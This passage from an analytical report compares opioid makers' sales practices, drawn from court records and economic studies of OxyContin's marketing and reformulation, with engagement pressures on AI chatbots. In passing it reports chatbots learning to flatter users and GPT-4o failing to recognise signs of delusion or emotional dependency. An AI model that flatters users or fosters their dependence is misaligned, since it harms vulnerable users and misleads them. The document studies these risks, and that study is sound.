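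Surveys give much larger numbers. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites surveys in which 16 percent of US adults had used AI for companionship and an estimated 8 percent of UK adults used it for emotional purposes every week. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72 percent had tried an AI companion, 52 percent used one regularly, and up to a third had chosen to discuss something important with one instead of a person.

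Both sets of figures can be right, because the companies counted messages or conversations and the surveys counted people. A student who sends 98 messages about homework and two about loneliness barely changes the companies' figures but counts as a whole person in the surveys. OpenAI's study also put each message under one topic, whereas *Living with AI Companions* let categories overlap, so a person who described a chatbot as "helper, adviser, mentor" counted as both a productivity user and a relational one. OpenAI's study left out users who had given their age as under 18, and Anthropic doesn't allow minors to use Claude. Neither company's study covered dedicated companion apps such as Replika, which reported more than 40 million users in 2025.

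Even a small share of ChatGPT's messages is a large number. In the OpenAI study, tutoring and teaching made up 10.2 percent of messages, or more than 260 million a day, which means 1.9 percent is about 48 million a day. Harm also doesn't have to come from the most common use. Alpert and colleagues report that before 2010, the share of people misusing OxyContin in a given year ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. And Brooks was discussing mathematics, so a count of companionship messages would leave those conversations out.

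The usage studies weaken the case against general assistants in one respect. If emotional conversations bring in little of OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue, either company could make them safer without losing much revenue. A companion app would risk more of its revenue by doing the same, because it sells those conversations.

### Chatbot output as speech

American courts protect a good deal of commercial persuasion. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records in marketing drugs to them. The same month, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and rejected the argument that interactivity made games different. If the First Amendment protects drug marketing and violent games, a conversation about grief or politics has a strong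 claim to protection too. A regulator who orders a chatbot to agree less is also deciding which opinions it may express. The FDA never had to make that kind of decision when it approved a drug's label.

The First Amendment doesn't protect false claims made to sell a product, and Purdue's 2007 guilty plea was for such claims. A company that advertised its chatbot as safe for children while knowing it wasn't could hardly rely on that protection. Governments could also regulate age checks, notifications or a company's statements about testing without dictating what a chatbot says, although some of those rules would raise their own speech questions. The First Amendment limits what a government may do about engagement-driven design, but it has no bearing on whether such design harms people.

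### When a restriction makes things worse

In August 2010 Purdue stopped supplying the original OxyContin to pharmacies and replaced it with a tablet that was hard to crush or dissolve. Patients who swallowed it whole got the same pain relief. Self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014. But many people who had been crushing the old tablets switched to heroin.

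Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, looked for the month when national trends changed and found that heroin deaths turned sharply upward in the month after the reformulation. Use of the seven other opioids that the DEA tracks did not turn downward at that time, so a general crackdown on opioids is an unlikely explanation. They also grouped states by their earlier heroin deaths and oxycodone consumption. Heroin deaths grew in every group, and most in states that had been above the median on both. Deaths from heroin and other opioids combined did not fall.

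Alpert and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how an outcome changed in more exposed and less exposed places. A crush-resistant tablet should matter most where many people had misused the old one. Their basic equation for heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state s and year t was:

Y(s,t) = α(s) + γ(t) + δ(t) × M(s) + ε(s,t)

Here M(s) is the percentage of people in the state who misused OxyContin in 2004–2009. The term α(s) allows for lasting differences between states, γ(t) for changes that affected the whole country in a given year, and ε(s,t) for everything unexplained. The coefficient δ(t) measures the extra heroin deaths associated with each additional percentage point of earlier misuse.

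Before 2010, heroin death rates were nearly identical in high-misuse and low-misuse states and moved together. They diverged after the switch. By 2013, each additional percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000, after adjusting for demographics and drug policies. One percentage point is slightly more than the gap in misuse between Illinois and Rhode Island. The result held without Florida, which was closing its "pill mill" clinics at the time. Earlier misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths, and cocaine deaths showed no similar pattern.

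To estimate the national effect, Alpert and colleagues calculated how much heroin deaths would have grown between 2010 and 2013 in a hypothetical state with no OxyContin misuse. The result was 21 percent, compared with actual growth of 101 percent, which implies that the new tablet caused as much as 80 percent of the growth. No such state exists, so the 80 percent is an extrapolation, and the evidence that the tablet caused a large increase is much stronger than the evidence for that exact share. The study found no net fall in total overdose deaths, though its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest change.

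Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the states to 2017 and found that the later results were worse. Deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly illegal fentanyl, began to rise faster in the more exposed states in 2013. Cocaine deaths followed, mostly in cases that also involved synthetic opioids. A state whose earlier misuse rate was one standard deviation (0.23 percentage points) higher had about 4.7 more overdose deaths of all kinds per 100,000 people in 2017. Powell and Pacula think the new customers for illegal opioids attracted suppliers who stretched heroin with cheap fentanyl. Their national calculation implies that the 2017 overdose rate was more than double what it would have been with the old tablet, though they caution that this too is an extrapolation. They also found that first-time admissions for heroin treatment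 rose in the more exposed states, although supporters of the new tablet had expected fewer people to become dependent.

Graham and colleagues found that some OxyContin users first moved to Opana ER, a similar legal painkiller made by Endo, instead of heroin. By January 2012, Opana ER's growth equalled about 41 percent of the fall in OxyContin use. Endo made its own tablet harder to crush the next month, and the states where Opana ER had become popular then saw another wave of heroin deaths.

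People who favour regulating chatbots can reply that Purdue changed the tablet 14 years after launch, when many users were already dependent, and that nobody ensured they had treatment. Graham and colleagues themselves recommend careful regulation from the outset wherever such drugs are not yet in wide use. DiMario, Knight and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 80 internal documents in *Purdue’s development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* and concluded that Purdue first proposed the tablet to protect its patents from a generic competitor. Purdue slowed the work after winning its patent case in 2006, and resumed it when regulation was about to make the new tablet useful against competitors. Purdue's motive doesn't change the number of deaths, but it shows that a company may delay a safety measure until it is profitable.

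Two chatbot companies have also taken away something users were attached to. OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Some users said they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, when, by its own figures, only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. OpenAI had acknowledged in its August 2025 statement that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025, after first limiting them to two hours a day. Some teenagers described grief at losing their characters.

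These reactions are very weak evidence of harm from restriction. They show that some people were attached, which critics read as dependence and defenders as proof of value. Users who felt better without the product had little reason to post about it. No published study appears to have followed either group to see whether they became lonelier, recovered, or moved to apps with fewer safeguards, the closest parallel to switching to heroin. OpenAI could start by comparing heavy and light users of GPT-4o before and after February 2026, much as economists compared states. Its records would not show who had left for another company's chatbot, so it would also need to survey users.

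### Four questions that divide the two sides

Physical dependence and overdose are real differences, and few people on either side would deny them. The remaining disagreement is mostly about four questions of fact:

1. Did ordinary business targets produce the conduct at the opioid companies? If common kinds of quota and bonus were enough, any company with engagement targets has reason to worry. If the conduct required executives who were determined to deceive, the comparison applies only to companies run by such people.
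2. Did promotion cause the harm? Medical groups were already urging doctors to treat pain more aggressively in the mid-1990s, as Evans and colleagues note, and prescribing might have risen steeply without Purdue's sales visits. The less the marketing did, the less the opioid cases can teach about commercial pressure.
3. Does pressure for engagement change what chatbots do? A company can raise retention by making its chatbot more accurate, and a chatbot can learn to flatter from raters who like praise, even if nobody has set an engagement target.
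4. Could outsiders detect the pressure? Purdue's records became public through years of litigation. If harmful design leaves distinctive traces in a company's targets, experiments or chatbot replies, an auditor could find them much sooner. If the traces look the same as those of a product that people simply like, even full access to the company's files might not settle the matter.

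## What opioid companies' internal documents show

Purdue, Mallinckrodt and Insys ran their sales forces with quotas, bonuses, lists of promising doctors and discount coupons, as many drug companies do. Their emails, slides and spreadsheets often show when people inside each company learned that a doctor or pharmacy was supplying the illegal market, and whether the selling then stopped. This information helps readers judge whether those sales tools could produce the conduct that ended in court.

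The fullest account of Purdue's later marketing comes from McKinsey, a management consulting firm that worked for Purdue on 75 projects between 2004 and 2019 and earned about $93.5 million. McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to end criminal and civil investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations into McKinsey* (2024). It also accepted as true everything in the department's *Agreed Statement of Facts*. Purdue did not sign that statement, so it is an admission by McKinsey only. In the civil settlement, the department contends that McKinsey knowingly caused false claims to be submitted to public health insurers, but McKinsey admits only the underlying facts.

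Purdue's admissions take up four pages of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement with Purdue Pharma L.P* (2020). A much longer addendum sets out civil allegations, which Purdue denied except where its guilty plea covered them. The criminal charge, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information*, is also far more detailed than Purdue's admissions.

### Ranking doctors by past prescriptions

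Firms such as IMS Health collect pharmacy records of what each doctor prescribes and sell them to drug companies. Mallinckrodt, which sold more opioid doses than any other US manufacturer between 2006 and 2014, paid about $5 million a year for this data. The figure comes from *Diverting Data and Drugs* (Lentacker, Pham and Chernesky, 2024), a study of the 1.4 million company records that Mallinckrodt had to release under a settlement.

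Purdue used such records to sort prescribers into ten groups, called deciles, each of which wrote about a tenth of all prescriptions. In a table from Purdue's 2013 marketing plan, the top decile has 353 prescribers, who wrote about 1,750 prescriptions each between January and July. The bottom decile has 99,825 prescribers, who wrote about six each. A sales representative who can make seven visits a day has an obvious reason to start with the top decile.

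The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that from 2010 to 2013 Purdue told its representatives to focus on the top three deciles, which made up 1.5 percent of prescribers and wrote 80 percent of OxyContin prescriptions. The 80 percent figure looks too high, because the top three deciles in the 2013 table are also 1.5 percent of prescribers but wrote only about 30 percent of the prescriptions. The 80 percent figure seems to come from an estimate executives made in June 2010. Prescribing was highly concentrated by either figure.

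OxyContin sales fell after Purdue introduced a harder-to-crush tablet in 2010, and in May 2013 Purdue hired McKinsey to help raise them, paying it $7.45 million for the project. McKinsey called its proposal "Turbocharging the Sales Engine", and Purdue renamed it "Evolve to Excellence". McKinsey calculated that prescribers who received no visits from sales representatives accounted for 75 percent of the decline. Representatives were reaching more than 70 percent of prescribers in each of the top three deciles by prescription volume, but only 47 percent in the fifth. McKinsey recommended more visits to the top five deciles and less freedom for representatives to choose whom they saw. It also replaced the ranking by volume alone with a score that included a doctor's specialty, willingness to switch brands and preference for generic drugs. McKinsey expected better targeting to bring in more than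 $100 million a year.

Little of this advice was specific to opioids. One consultant said the recommended steps "typically deliver 5+% net revenue impact". But while a doctor who prescribes an unusual amount of a blood pressure drug probably has many patients with high blood pressure, unusually high OxyContin prescribing may mean that a doctor is supplying people who abuse or resell it. McKinsey admits that some of the doctors it selected wrote 25 times as many OxyContin prescriptions as similar colleagues. It also admits that the visits led to unsafe and medically unnecessary prescriptions that often ended in diversion, the movement of legal drugs to illegal use.

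In June 2016 McKinsey showed Purdue a list of clinics and hospital systems with high sales. At one clinic, ten prescribers had written almost 29,000 prescriptions for extended-release opioids, more than the 1,261 prescribers at a university teaching hospital. Federal prosecutors had indicted the clinic's owner on 114 counts two months earlier. Purdue had told its representatives in November 2014 to stop visiting him, but they kept visiting his colleagues, at least 1,500 times from October 2014.

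The owner appears to be Eugene Gosy, a pain specialist in New York State, since the number of counts, the month of the indictment and the 70-month sentence all match. Mallinckrodt, a competing company, had picked out Gosy by the same method. In late 2010 its sales team named him a "top target" for Exalgo, a new hydromorphone pill, and assigned nine people to win him over. They recorded that he rode a Harley and liked Rihanna, and took him to an expensive steakhouse, but he never prescribed much Exalgo.

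Insys also looked for doctors who might be easy to persuade. Its only opioid was Subsys, a fentanyl spray for sudden cancer pain in patients already taking other opioids. Lee et al. (2024) found that Insys pursued both high-volume prescribers and less experienced ones. In its 2014 and 2015 plans, Insys favoured community clinics, where cancer doctors had fewer pain specialists to consult, and smaller academic hospitals with fewer limits on prescribing. A company that ranks doctors by volume can end up targeting dangerous prescribers unintentionally. Insys's preference for doctors with less support is harder to explain as an accident, because somebody had to decide that isolated doctors were better sales targets.

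### Quotas and bonuses

In 2014, seven years after its guilty plea, Purdue still paid its sales representatives by volume. In the first quarter of that year, 72 percent of them earned an OxyContin bonus of at least $5,000, and more than 62 percent earned $11,000 or more in total. The head of the sales force attributed these earnings to the new targeting. Purdue could put representatives who missed their goals on corrective action plans, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's civil allegations.

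The same allegations describe an argument in January 2010 over Purdue's sales target. Executives proposed 3 percent growth for OxyContin. Richard Sackler, one of the family members on the board, thought this too low. An executive answered that he could not see prescriptions growing much faster and that the sales force would resent a higher target as "an imposition". Sackler took the matter to the board. At least as quoted, the executive cited the market and morale but did not mention how many patients needed the drug.

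Mallinckrodt divided the country into about 250 sales territories and used IMS data to set a goal for each. A representative who met the goal entered what the company called the "commission zone" and could earn up to $100 for each further prescription. The company also ran sales contests under the name Operation Change Agent.

Lentacker and colleagues describe how one sales representative tried to get more Exalgo prescriptions from Fathalla Mashali, a Boston-area doctor who prescribed many opioids but Exalgo only occasionally. "He may be writing Exalgo, but he's not doing it right," the representative's manager wrote. By April 2013, after some coaching, Mashali was the area's largest Exalgo prescriber. In July a pharmacy asked Mallinckrodt about a surge in prescriptions, and the manager guessed that Mashali was the cause. A performance review in early September praised the representative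 for making him "a steady writer who adds new patients each week". That month the sales team learned that Mashali had lost his licence and faced charges of inventing patient records. The manager responded by estimating how the closure of his practice would affect sales in Worcester. Mashali later received an eight-year prison sentence.

The pharmacy's question could have started an investigation, but it went to a sales team whose pay rose with the surge, so everyone there had a reason to take it as good news.

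One pharmacy chain, by contrast, stopped counting controlled drugs towards its pharmacists' bonuses under an agreement with the DEA. McKinsey told Purdue that this meant pharmacists lost money by taking the time to fill an opioid prescription. It calculated that the chain's reduced purchases accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the fall in OxyContin units between March and June 2013. The chain had also told pharmacists to watch for warning signs such as cash payment and patients who lived far away, so it is unclear how much the change in pay contributed. McKinsey advised Purdue to raise the matter with the chain's senior managers and to explore selling by mail order.

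### Higher doses, new patients and coupons

In 2009 the 80-milligram tablet, then the strongest OxyContin on sale, brought in 40 percent of the drug's revenue. That November McKinsey recommended that Purdue's sales representatives emphasise the "broad ranges of doses" available. It also suggested a message encouraging doctors it called "Chronic Pain Avoiders" to prescribe extended-release opioids to patients who were not already taking any opioid. McKinsey expected these and related changes to add $200 million to $400 million in revenue. Purdue presented the plan to its sales force in January 2010.

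Purdue earned more from stronger tablets whether or not the patient needed them. Some patients need more of an opioid as their bodies adjust to it, and a representative may lawfully tell a doctor which strengths exist. A Purdue executive had asked McKinsey for recommendations "regardless of what we think legal may or may not say", but he added that lawyers and medical staff would check the promotion before Purdue used it.

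Opioid companies used coupons to encourage patients to fill their prescriptions. Purdue's savings cards reduced what a patient paid at the pharmacy, and the company redeemed more than 2.9 million of them for OxyContin between August 2013 and 2019. Mallinckrodt found from IMS data that patients had failed to collect 8.1 percent of Exalgo prescriptions in 2012. Under its "Protect the Script" programme, representatives gave pharmacies coupons, as well as leaflets for patients who were afraid of opioids. Presumably some of the patients who didn't collect their prescriptions couldn't afford the drug and others had decided against taking it. Mallinckrodt counted both as lost prescriptions, just as a company measuring retention counts every user who leaves as a loss.

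### Pseudoaddiction and paid experts

In 1989 the physicians David Weissman and David Haddox described a 17-year-old with leukaemia whose demands for more painkillers looked like addiction. They argued that his pain was undertreated and called his behaviour "pseudoaddiction". Haddox later joined Purdue. The diagnosis may well be right for some patients, but it is dangerous as a general rule, because a doctor who follows it responds to signs of addiction by prescribing more of the drug. In 2015 Marion Greene and Andrew Chambers reviewed 224 medical articles that mentioned pseudoaddiction and found none that had tested the idea empirically.

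Several states alleged that Purdue taught doctors about pseudoaddiction through educational material, but the facts Purdue admitted in 2020 do not mention the concept. If the allegation is right, doctors who believed in pseudoaddiction may not have recognised a warning at all, whereas a quota gives a sales representative a reason to overlook one.

All three companies paid doctors to speak to other doctors about their drugs. Purdue's 2020 plea covered speaking fees and travel costs for two doctors, as well as its payments to the records company Practice Fusion. Insys set aside $2.3 million for its speaker programme in 2013, about half the proposed marketing budget for Subsys. In 2019 a jury convicted Insys executives of a racketeering conspiracy that used such fees as bribes.

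Mallinckrodt paid speakers $1,000 to $3,000 per talk and required them to have experience with the drug, which an audience would reasonably want. But it also dropped speakers who did not prescribe enough, so Lentacker and colleagues call the programme a disguised system of kickbacks. This is the historians' judgement, not a company admission like Purdue's or a verdict like the one in the Insys case.

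### Warnings at Purdue

From 2002 Purdue required its sales staff to report signs that a doctor was supplying people who abused or resold opioids. These signs included long queues of patients, very short appointments and prescriptions signed by unlicensed staff. Senior employees reviewed the reports and could place the doctor in "Region Zero", a list of prescribers the sales staff were no longer to visit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's charges, the company received reports or data about some 6,500 prescribers and pharmacies between 2007 and 2018.

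The charges describe what happened with a doctor in Nevada:

- In October 2009 a pharmacist complained that the doctor's patients were selling their prescriptions. Purdue's visits continued.
- In June 2010 the manager of a pharmacy reported that people called the doctor "Candyman" for putting every patient on the highest possible dose.
- In August 2010 Purdue placed the doctor in Region Zero. Five days later a marketing executive asked whether the company could still send the doctor savings cards. A senior employee in the abuse detection programme replied that it had sent them to such doctors before, "depending on the circumstances".
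- In October 2011 Purdue told its representatives to resume visits, although it knew that the doctor had let a nurse write opioid prescriptions unsupervised. A draft memorandum gave the doctor's lower opioid prescribing as one reason.

The visits went on until Purdue disbanded its opioid sales force in February 2018. Purdue earned more than $4.9 million from the doctor's OxyContin prescriptions after the first complaint and never reported the doctor to the DEA.

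In its guilty plea, Purdue admitted the same pattern with more than 100 prescribers, though in less detail. It also admitted giving figures for medical demand to the DEA without disclosing that Region Zero doctors had written over 1.4 million of the OxyContin prescriptions.

The new tablet Purdue introduced in 2010 gave it another way to find suspicious doctors. People who crushed the pills would want fewer of the new ones, so prescriptions should fall most among the doctors who supplied those people. Purdue found that OxyContin prescriptions from Region Zero doctors had dropped by 86 percent, which accounted for roughly 40 percent of the company's overall decline. McKinsey admits that much of the rest came from equally steep drops among high prescribers whom Purdue was still visiting. Stricter pharmacies and patients who disliked the new tablet may explain some of those drops, but the similarity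 should have led Purdue to look more closely at those doctors.

When OxyContin sales fell after the drug's reformulation, Purdue treated the decline as a sales problem. In April 2012 Richard Sackler asked what the company was doing to find "corrective actions". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's civil allegations, an executive told a colleague that the question surprised him because the decline was related to the reformulation. The following year Purdue hired McKinsey to win back sales, though Purdue's own study had linked some of those sales to abuse.

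In 2010, Purdue had asked McKinsey to map OxyContin abuse and predict where more would occur. The consultant in charge noticed that a small number of doctors wrote a large share of the prescriptions, some of them "for unclear reasons". Purdue shelved the study in March 2012, after it had trouble obtaining detailed prescriber data for McKinsey. When Evolve to Excellence began, McKinsey used the same kind of IMS data to choose which doctors should get more visits.

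A few people objected to the plan or its results. In July 2013 the in-house lawyer who knew most about preventing abuse pointed out mistakes in McKinsey's analysis. A senior McKinsey partner complained to Purdue's leaders that this was "outside the process", and two months later a Purdue executive asked McKinsey for examples of the company's excessive "conservatism". In January 2014 a McKinsey consultant passed on feedback that the lists of doctors to visit still included Region Zero names. In February Purdue's sales manager for South Florida wrote that 10 to 15 percent of her team's targets were unsuitable, in some cases because of a pending abuse report. Purdue's managers told McKinsey that they would keep cleaning up the lists, but that a doctor who had been reported would stay on them until the legal department put the doctor in Region Zero.

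In December 2017, McKinsey suggested that Purdue pay insurers about $7,000 for each overdose or case of opioid addiction linked to OxyContin. It estimated about 50 such cases a year for every million people insured, and a possible cost of $52.8 million to $123 million across Purdue's seven largest insurance accounts. The payments were meant to keep insurers covering the drug, and Purdue never adopted the idea. But the proposal shows that by then a company could estimate at least part of the harm in dollars.

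### Mallinckrodt's orders to Florida

Besides Exalgo, Mallinckrodt made cheap generic oxycodone, which it sold through wholesalers. A wholesaler paid the catalogue price and, after reselling the pills, could claim part of it back through a discount called a chargeback. The claim had to state which pharmacy or clinic had bought the pills, when, and how many, so Mallinckrodt could see where they went. The law required manufacturers to look for suspicious orders and report them to the DEA.

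Between 2008 and 2012, nearly half of Mallinckrodt's oxycodone tablets went through pharmacies or doctors' offices in Florida, where "pill mill" clinics sold prescriptions to people from many other states. By 2009, the company's compliance team was using chargeback data to trace bottles to these clinics. The team identified several smaller wholesalers that sent all or nearly all of their stock to Florida.

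Mallinckrodt had its account managers do much of the work of checking wholesalers, although their annual bonuses for sales to those wholesalers could exceed $100,000. They earned nothing extra for stopping a suspicious order. The DEA advised against giving sales staff this role because of their bias. Mallinckrodt knew of the advice by 2008 but kept the arrangement.

When Mallinckrodt's software flagged an order, staff labelled it "peculiar" rather than "suspicious", which avoided the duty to report suspicious orders. An account manager then asked the wholesaler for an explanation, and almost any answer was enough, including that sales had increased. The New Hampshire attorney general's office calculated that the software flagged 37,817 of about 53 million orders between 2003 and 2011. Mallinckrodt stopped and reported 33 of them, fewer than one in a thousand. Many flagged orders were probably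 legitimate, so it is unclear how many the company should have stopped and reported. But it reported none from August 2008 to October 2010, while Florida's pill mills were booming, and it is hard to believe that every order flagged then was legitimate.

In August 2010 a Mallinckrodt analyst warned account managers that more than 50 Florida pharmacies, cut off by one wholesaler, were now buying from another, KeySource Medical. She added that Mallinckrodt was not suggesting that KeySource cut them off too. One account manager forwarded the list, commenting "I still don't buy off on this information". Lentacker and colleagues found no sign of further action before KeySource lost its licence to distribute controlled drugs less than a year later. A month after the analyst's warning, KeySource asked the same manager about a pharmacy ordering large amounts of oxycodone. He told his contact there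 that the pharmacy was also buying from four other wholesalers, a common way to avoid detection, and asked the contact to keep quiet about it.

Howard Davis, an outside consultant and former DEA agent, objected more directly. He told the head of compliance in a 2010 memorandum that he could see little purpose in the monitoring system beyond "absolving liability". The head of compliance had been estimating how much business the company would lose if it made its checks stricter, and had asked what fines other companies had paid for breaking the rules.

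### How much ordinary targets explain

The records support the idea that ordinary sales targets can start this kind of harm. Purdue and Mallinckrodt were competitors, but both ranked doctors by prescription volume, paid staff for more prescriptions, and ended up courting doctors who later went to prison. A corrupt doctor would already be near the top of the list, so nobody had to tell representatives to look for one.

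Targets explain less of what happened afterwards. At both companies, specific people received specific warnings and decided to carry on. Many of them, most clearly Mallinckrodt's account managers, were paid in a way that gave them a reason to do so. But the Purdue employee who approved savings cards for Region Zero doctors worked in the abuse programme, and the charges include no allegation that sales affected that person's pay. Purdue's misleading reports to the DEA and Insys's bribes went further, and targets alone don't explain them, since many people work under a quota without committing crimes.

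Even if an AI company had no plan to harm users, that would be weak reassurance. It would be more useful to know who receives a warning about harmful use, whether that person loses anything by acting on it, and whether anyone else can overrule that person's decision.

### What the records leave out

Both lawyers and researchers selected the documents behind these conclusions. Lee et al. searched a collection of more than 1.5 million Insys documents for terms such as "oncology" and "sales", then based their account on 21 key documents. That method is good at finding cancer marketing plans but poor at showing how typical they were. It also left out trial transcripts, where an employee's objection might appear.

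Legal privilege keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential, which leaves a particular gap in the documents available from Purdue. Its legal department decided which doctors went into Region Zero, and employees told McKinsey that Purdue was a "law firm that occasionally sells drugs". The papers that outsiders cannot read may therefore contain the strongest objections, legal advice that the visits were acceptable, or both.

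The surviving record is incomplete. In August 2018 a senior McKinsey partner who knew of investigations into Purdue deleted his Purdue files, including a folder of more than 100 items. Another consultant had avoided emailing a colleague about Purdue because he did not want to create a trail. McKinsey (2024) apologised for the deletions and for its work for Purdue. People who expect a lawsuit write less down, so later documents may show less misconduct than occurred.

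Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. A Mallinckrodt manager wrote in 2011 that Gosy was "actually quite conservative" and seemed to be "a man of high integrity". The manager was wrong, but a doctor with thousands of pain patients will prescribe a lot of opioids even if every prescription is proper. The court papers don't show how many of the 353 prescribers in Purdue's top decile did nothing wrong, so it is unclear how strong a warning high volume was. Hindsight is less of a problem with the pharmacists' complaints about the Nevada doctor, because the pharmacists described particular behaviour at the time.

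The hardest gap to fill is the lack of other companies to compare with. Outsiders can read these files because the companies were sued, and no similar archive exists for drug companies that paid representatives by sales volume and behaved well. Such companies were probably common. Lentacker and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of US drug representatives grew from 38,000 in 1995 to 100,000 in 2005, and most of them were not selling opioids. Their employers' files might contain the same deciles, quotas and talk of turbocharging sales, along with complaints that managers took seriously. The opioid records can show how volume-based pay weakened a company's response to warnings, but not how often this happens.

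## Whether marketing caused the prescribing and the deaths

Purdue's emails and budgets show how it sold OxyContin, but not how much doctors would have prescribed without the visits, coupons and conferences. Purdue and McKinsey both believed that the sales force worked, but companies usually believe this about their own marketing, and a consultant hired to improve it has little reason to disagree. Economists have instead tried to measure the effect using records of prescriptions and deaths.

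The effect of OxyContin's marketing is hard to isolate because Purdue began selling the drug across the whole US in January 1996, which left no state without it to use as a comparison. Comparing the years before and after the launch would mix the effect of marketing with the effects of other changes. Attitudes to pain were changing in the same years. The American Pain Society campaigned for doctors to treat pain as the "fifth vital sign", and in 2001 the organisation that accredits US hospitals began requiring doctors to assess it. The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton have also argued that worsening economic and cultural conditions led to more "deaths of despair", meaning deaths from suicide, alcohol and drug overdoses.

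Comparing places instead of years can also mislead, because sales representatives prefer doctors who already prescribe a lot. A county with many visits and many deaths may have had such doctors before any representative arrived. To isolate the effect of marketing, researchers need places that received less of it for a reason unrelated to how many people would have overdosed anyway.

The evidence weakens one rival explanation, that economic distress caused the epidemic. Currie and Schwandt (2023), in *The Opioid Epidemic Was Not Caused by Economic Distress*, report little relationship between the opioid crisis and job opportunities at the time. Areas and generations that had experienced poor job markets did have more opioid deaths later, but the effect was modest relative to the size of the epidemic. The supply of opioids is therefore the likelier cause, but supply includes doctors' changing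 beliefs and other companies' drugs as well as Purdue's marketing.

### Prescription forms in five states

In *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021) used Purdue's own files to find a suitable comparison. They obtained the company's launch plan, focus-group research and OxyContin budgets for 1996 to 2002 through public records requests in Florida, Washington and West Virginia.

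These documents repeatedly mention triplicate programmes, which required doctors to prescribe schedule II drugs on a three-part form issued by the state. The doctor kept one copy and gave the patient two for the pharmacy, which kept one and sent the other to a state agency. The agency could then look for unusual prescribing. When OxyContin went on sale, five states had triplicate programmes: California (since 1939), Illinois (1961), Idaho (1967), New York (1972) and Texas (1982).

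Doctors had to buy the forms and store their copies for years. In 2001 only 57.6 percent of California's doctors requested any, so the rest could not prescribe schedule II opioids.

In 1995 the research firm Groups Plus ran focus groups for Purdue. It reported that doctors in triplicate states disliked the paperwork and felt "a high level of anxiety" at the thought of the government questioning their judgement. Only a few expected ever to prescribe OxyContin. Other research for Purdue found that 14 percent of doctors in triplicate states mentioned oxycodone products as a treatment for moderately severe pain, compared with 37 percent elsewhere. Groups Plus concluded that "the product should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states". It thought doctors in triplicate states would write so few prescriptions that a separate marketing effort would probably not be worthwhile.

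The five states had adopted their forms long before OxyContin existed, so the forms can't have been a response to OxyContin deaths. But the forms greatly reduced how much OxyContin those states received. In 2000, suppliers delivered over 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person to the other states as to the triplicate states. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, has records going back to the drug's launch in 1996. That year, four of the five states with the fewest OxyContin prescriptions per person were triplicate states. The exception was Idaho, which was about to replace its three-part form with a two-part one.

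### The estimated effect on deaths

Alpert and colleagues then compared overdose deaths in the two groups of states with an event study, a form of difference-in-differences that gives a separate estimate for each year:

Y(s,t) = α(s) + γ(t) + Σₖ β(k) × N(s) × 1(t = k) + ε(s,t)

Y(s,t) now counts all overdose deaths per 100,000 people, and α(s), γ(t) and ε(s,t) do the same work as in the equation for the crush-resistant tablet. Here α(s) removes the triplicate states' higher starting rates, which came partly from cocaine, and γ(t) removes any effect of the new coding system for causes of death that the US adopted in 1999. The remaining terms are different:

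- N(s) is 1 for a state without a triplicate programme in 1996 and 0 for the five triplicate states. It keeps the same value even after a state drops its forms.
- 1(t = k) is 1 when the year is k and 0 otherwise, so each year uses only its own β.
- β(k) is the effect the economists wanted to know. It measures how much more deaths had risen in the other states than in the triplicate states between a base year and year k. If deaths had risen by 5 per 100,000 in the other states and by 2 in the triplicate states, β would be 3.

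β measures the effect of greater exposure to OxyContin only if deaths in the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened, but if the trends had already differed before 1996, the assumption would be hard to believe. The estimates for 1983 to 1995 are close to zero. After the launch they rise slowly at first, to 0.28 deaths per 100,000 in 1997 and 2.20 in 2002, and reach 11.32 in 2017.

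Averages for three periods show the same growth:

| Years | Additional overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people | Increase over the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

In 1996–2000 the other states had 5.46 deaths per 100,000 people a year. Subtracting the estimated effect of 1.29 gives an expected rate of 4.17, so the estimated effect is 31 percent of the expected rate.

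From 1996 to 2017, states without triplicate programs averaged 12.32 overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year. Alpert and colleagues estimate that this rate would have been 4.21 lower, a 34 percent reduction, if those states had had triplicate programs when OxyContin launched. For opioid deaths alone, the estimated reduction is 3.16 from an average of 6.98, or 45 percent. Until 2010, the gap between the two groups came from deaths involving the category of opioids that includes OxyContin. Later it came increasingly from heroin and fentanyl deaths, which is consistent with the reformulation studies.

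### Other differences between the states

Four of the five triplicate states are among the largest in the country, and the five may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to prescription forms. The most persuasive check uses hydrocodone, a close substitute for oxycodone sold under names such as Vicodin. Until 2014 most hydrocodone products were in schedule III, so doctors in triplicate states could prescribe them without the special form. If people in those states had been in less pain or less despair, or had had more cautious doctors, they should have used less hydrocodone too. But suppliers delivered almost the same amount per person to both groups of states throughout the period. Similarly, in surveys for 2004–2013, many more people misused OxyContin outside the triplicate states, but misuse of other painkillers barely differed.

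The trend in overdose deaths changed when OxyContin arrived in 1996, but the trends in other deaths of despair did not. Suicides were already rising faster outside the triplicate states before then and continued to do so, and alcohol-related liver deaths also continued an earlier trend.

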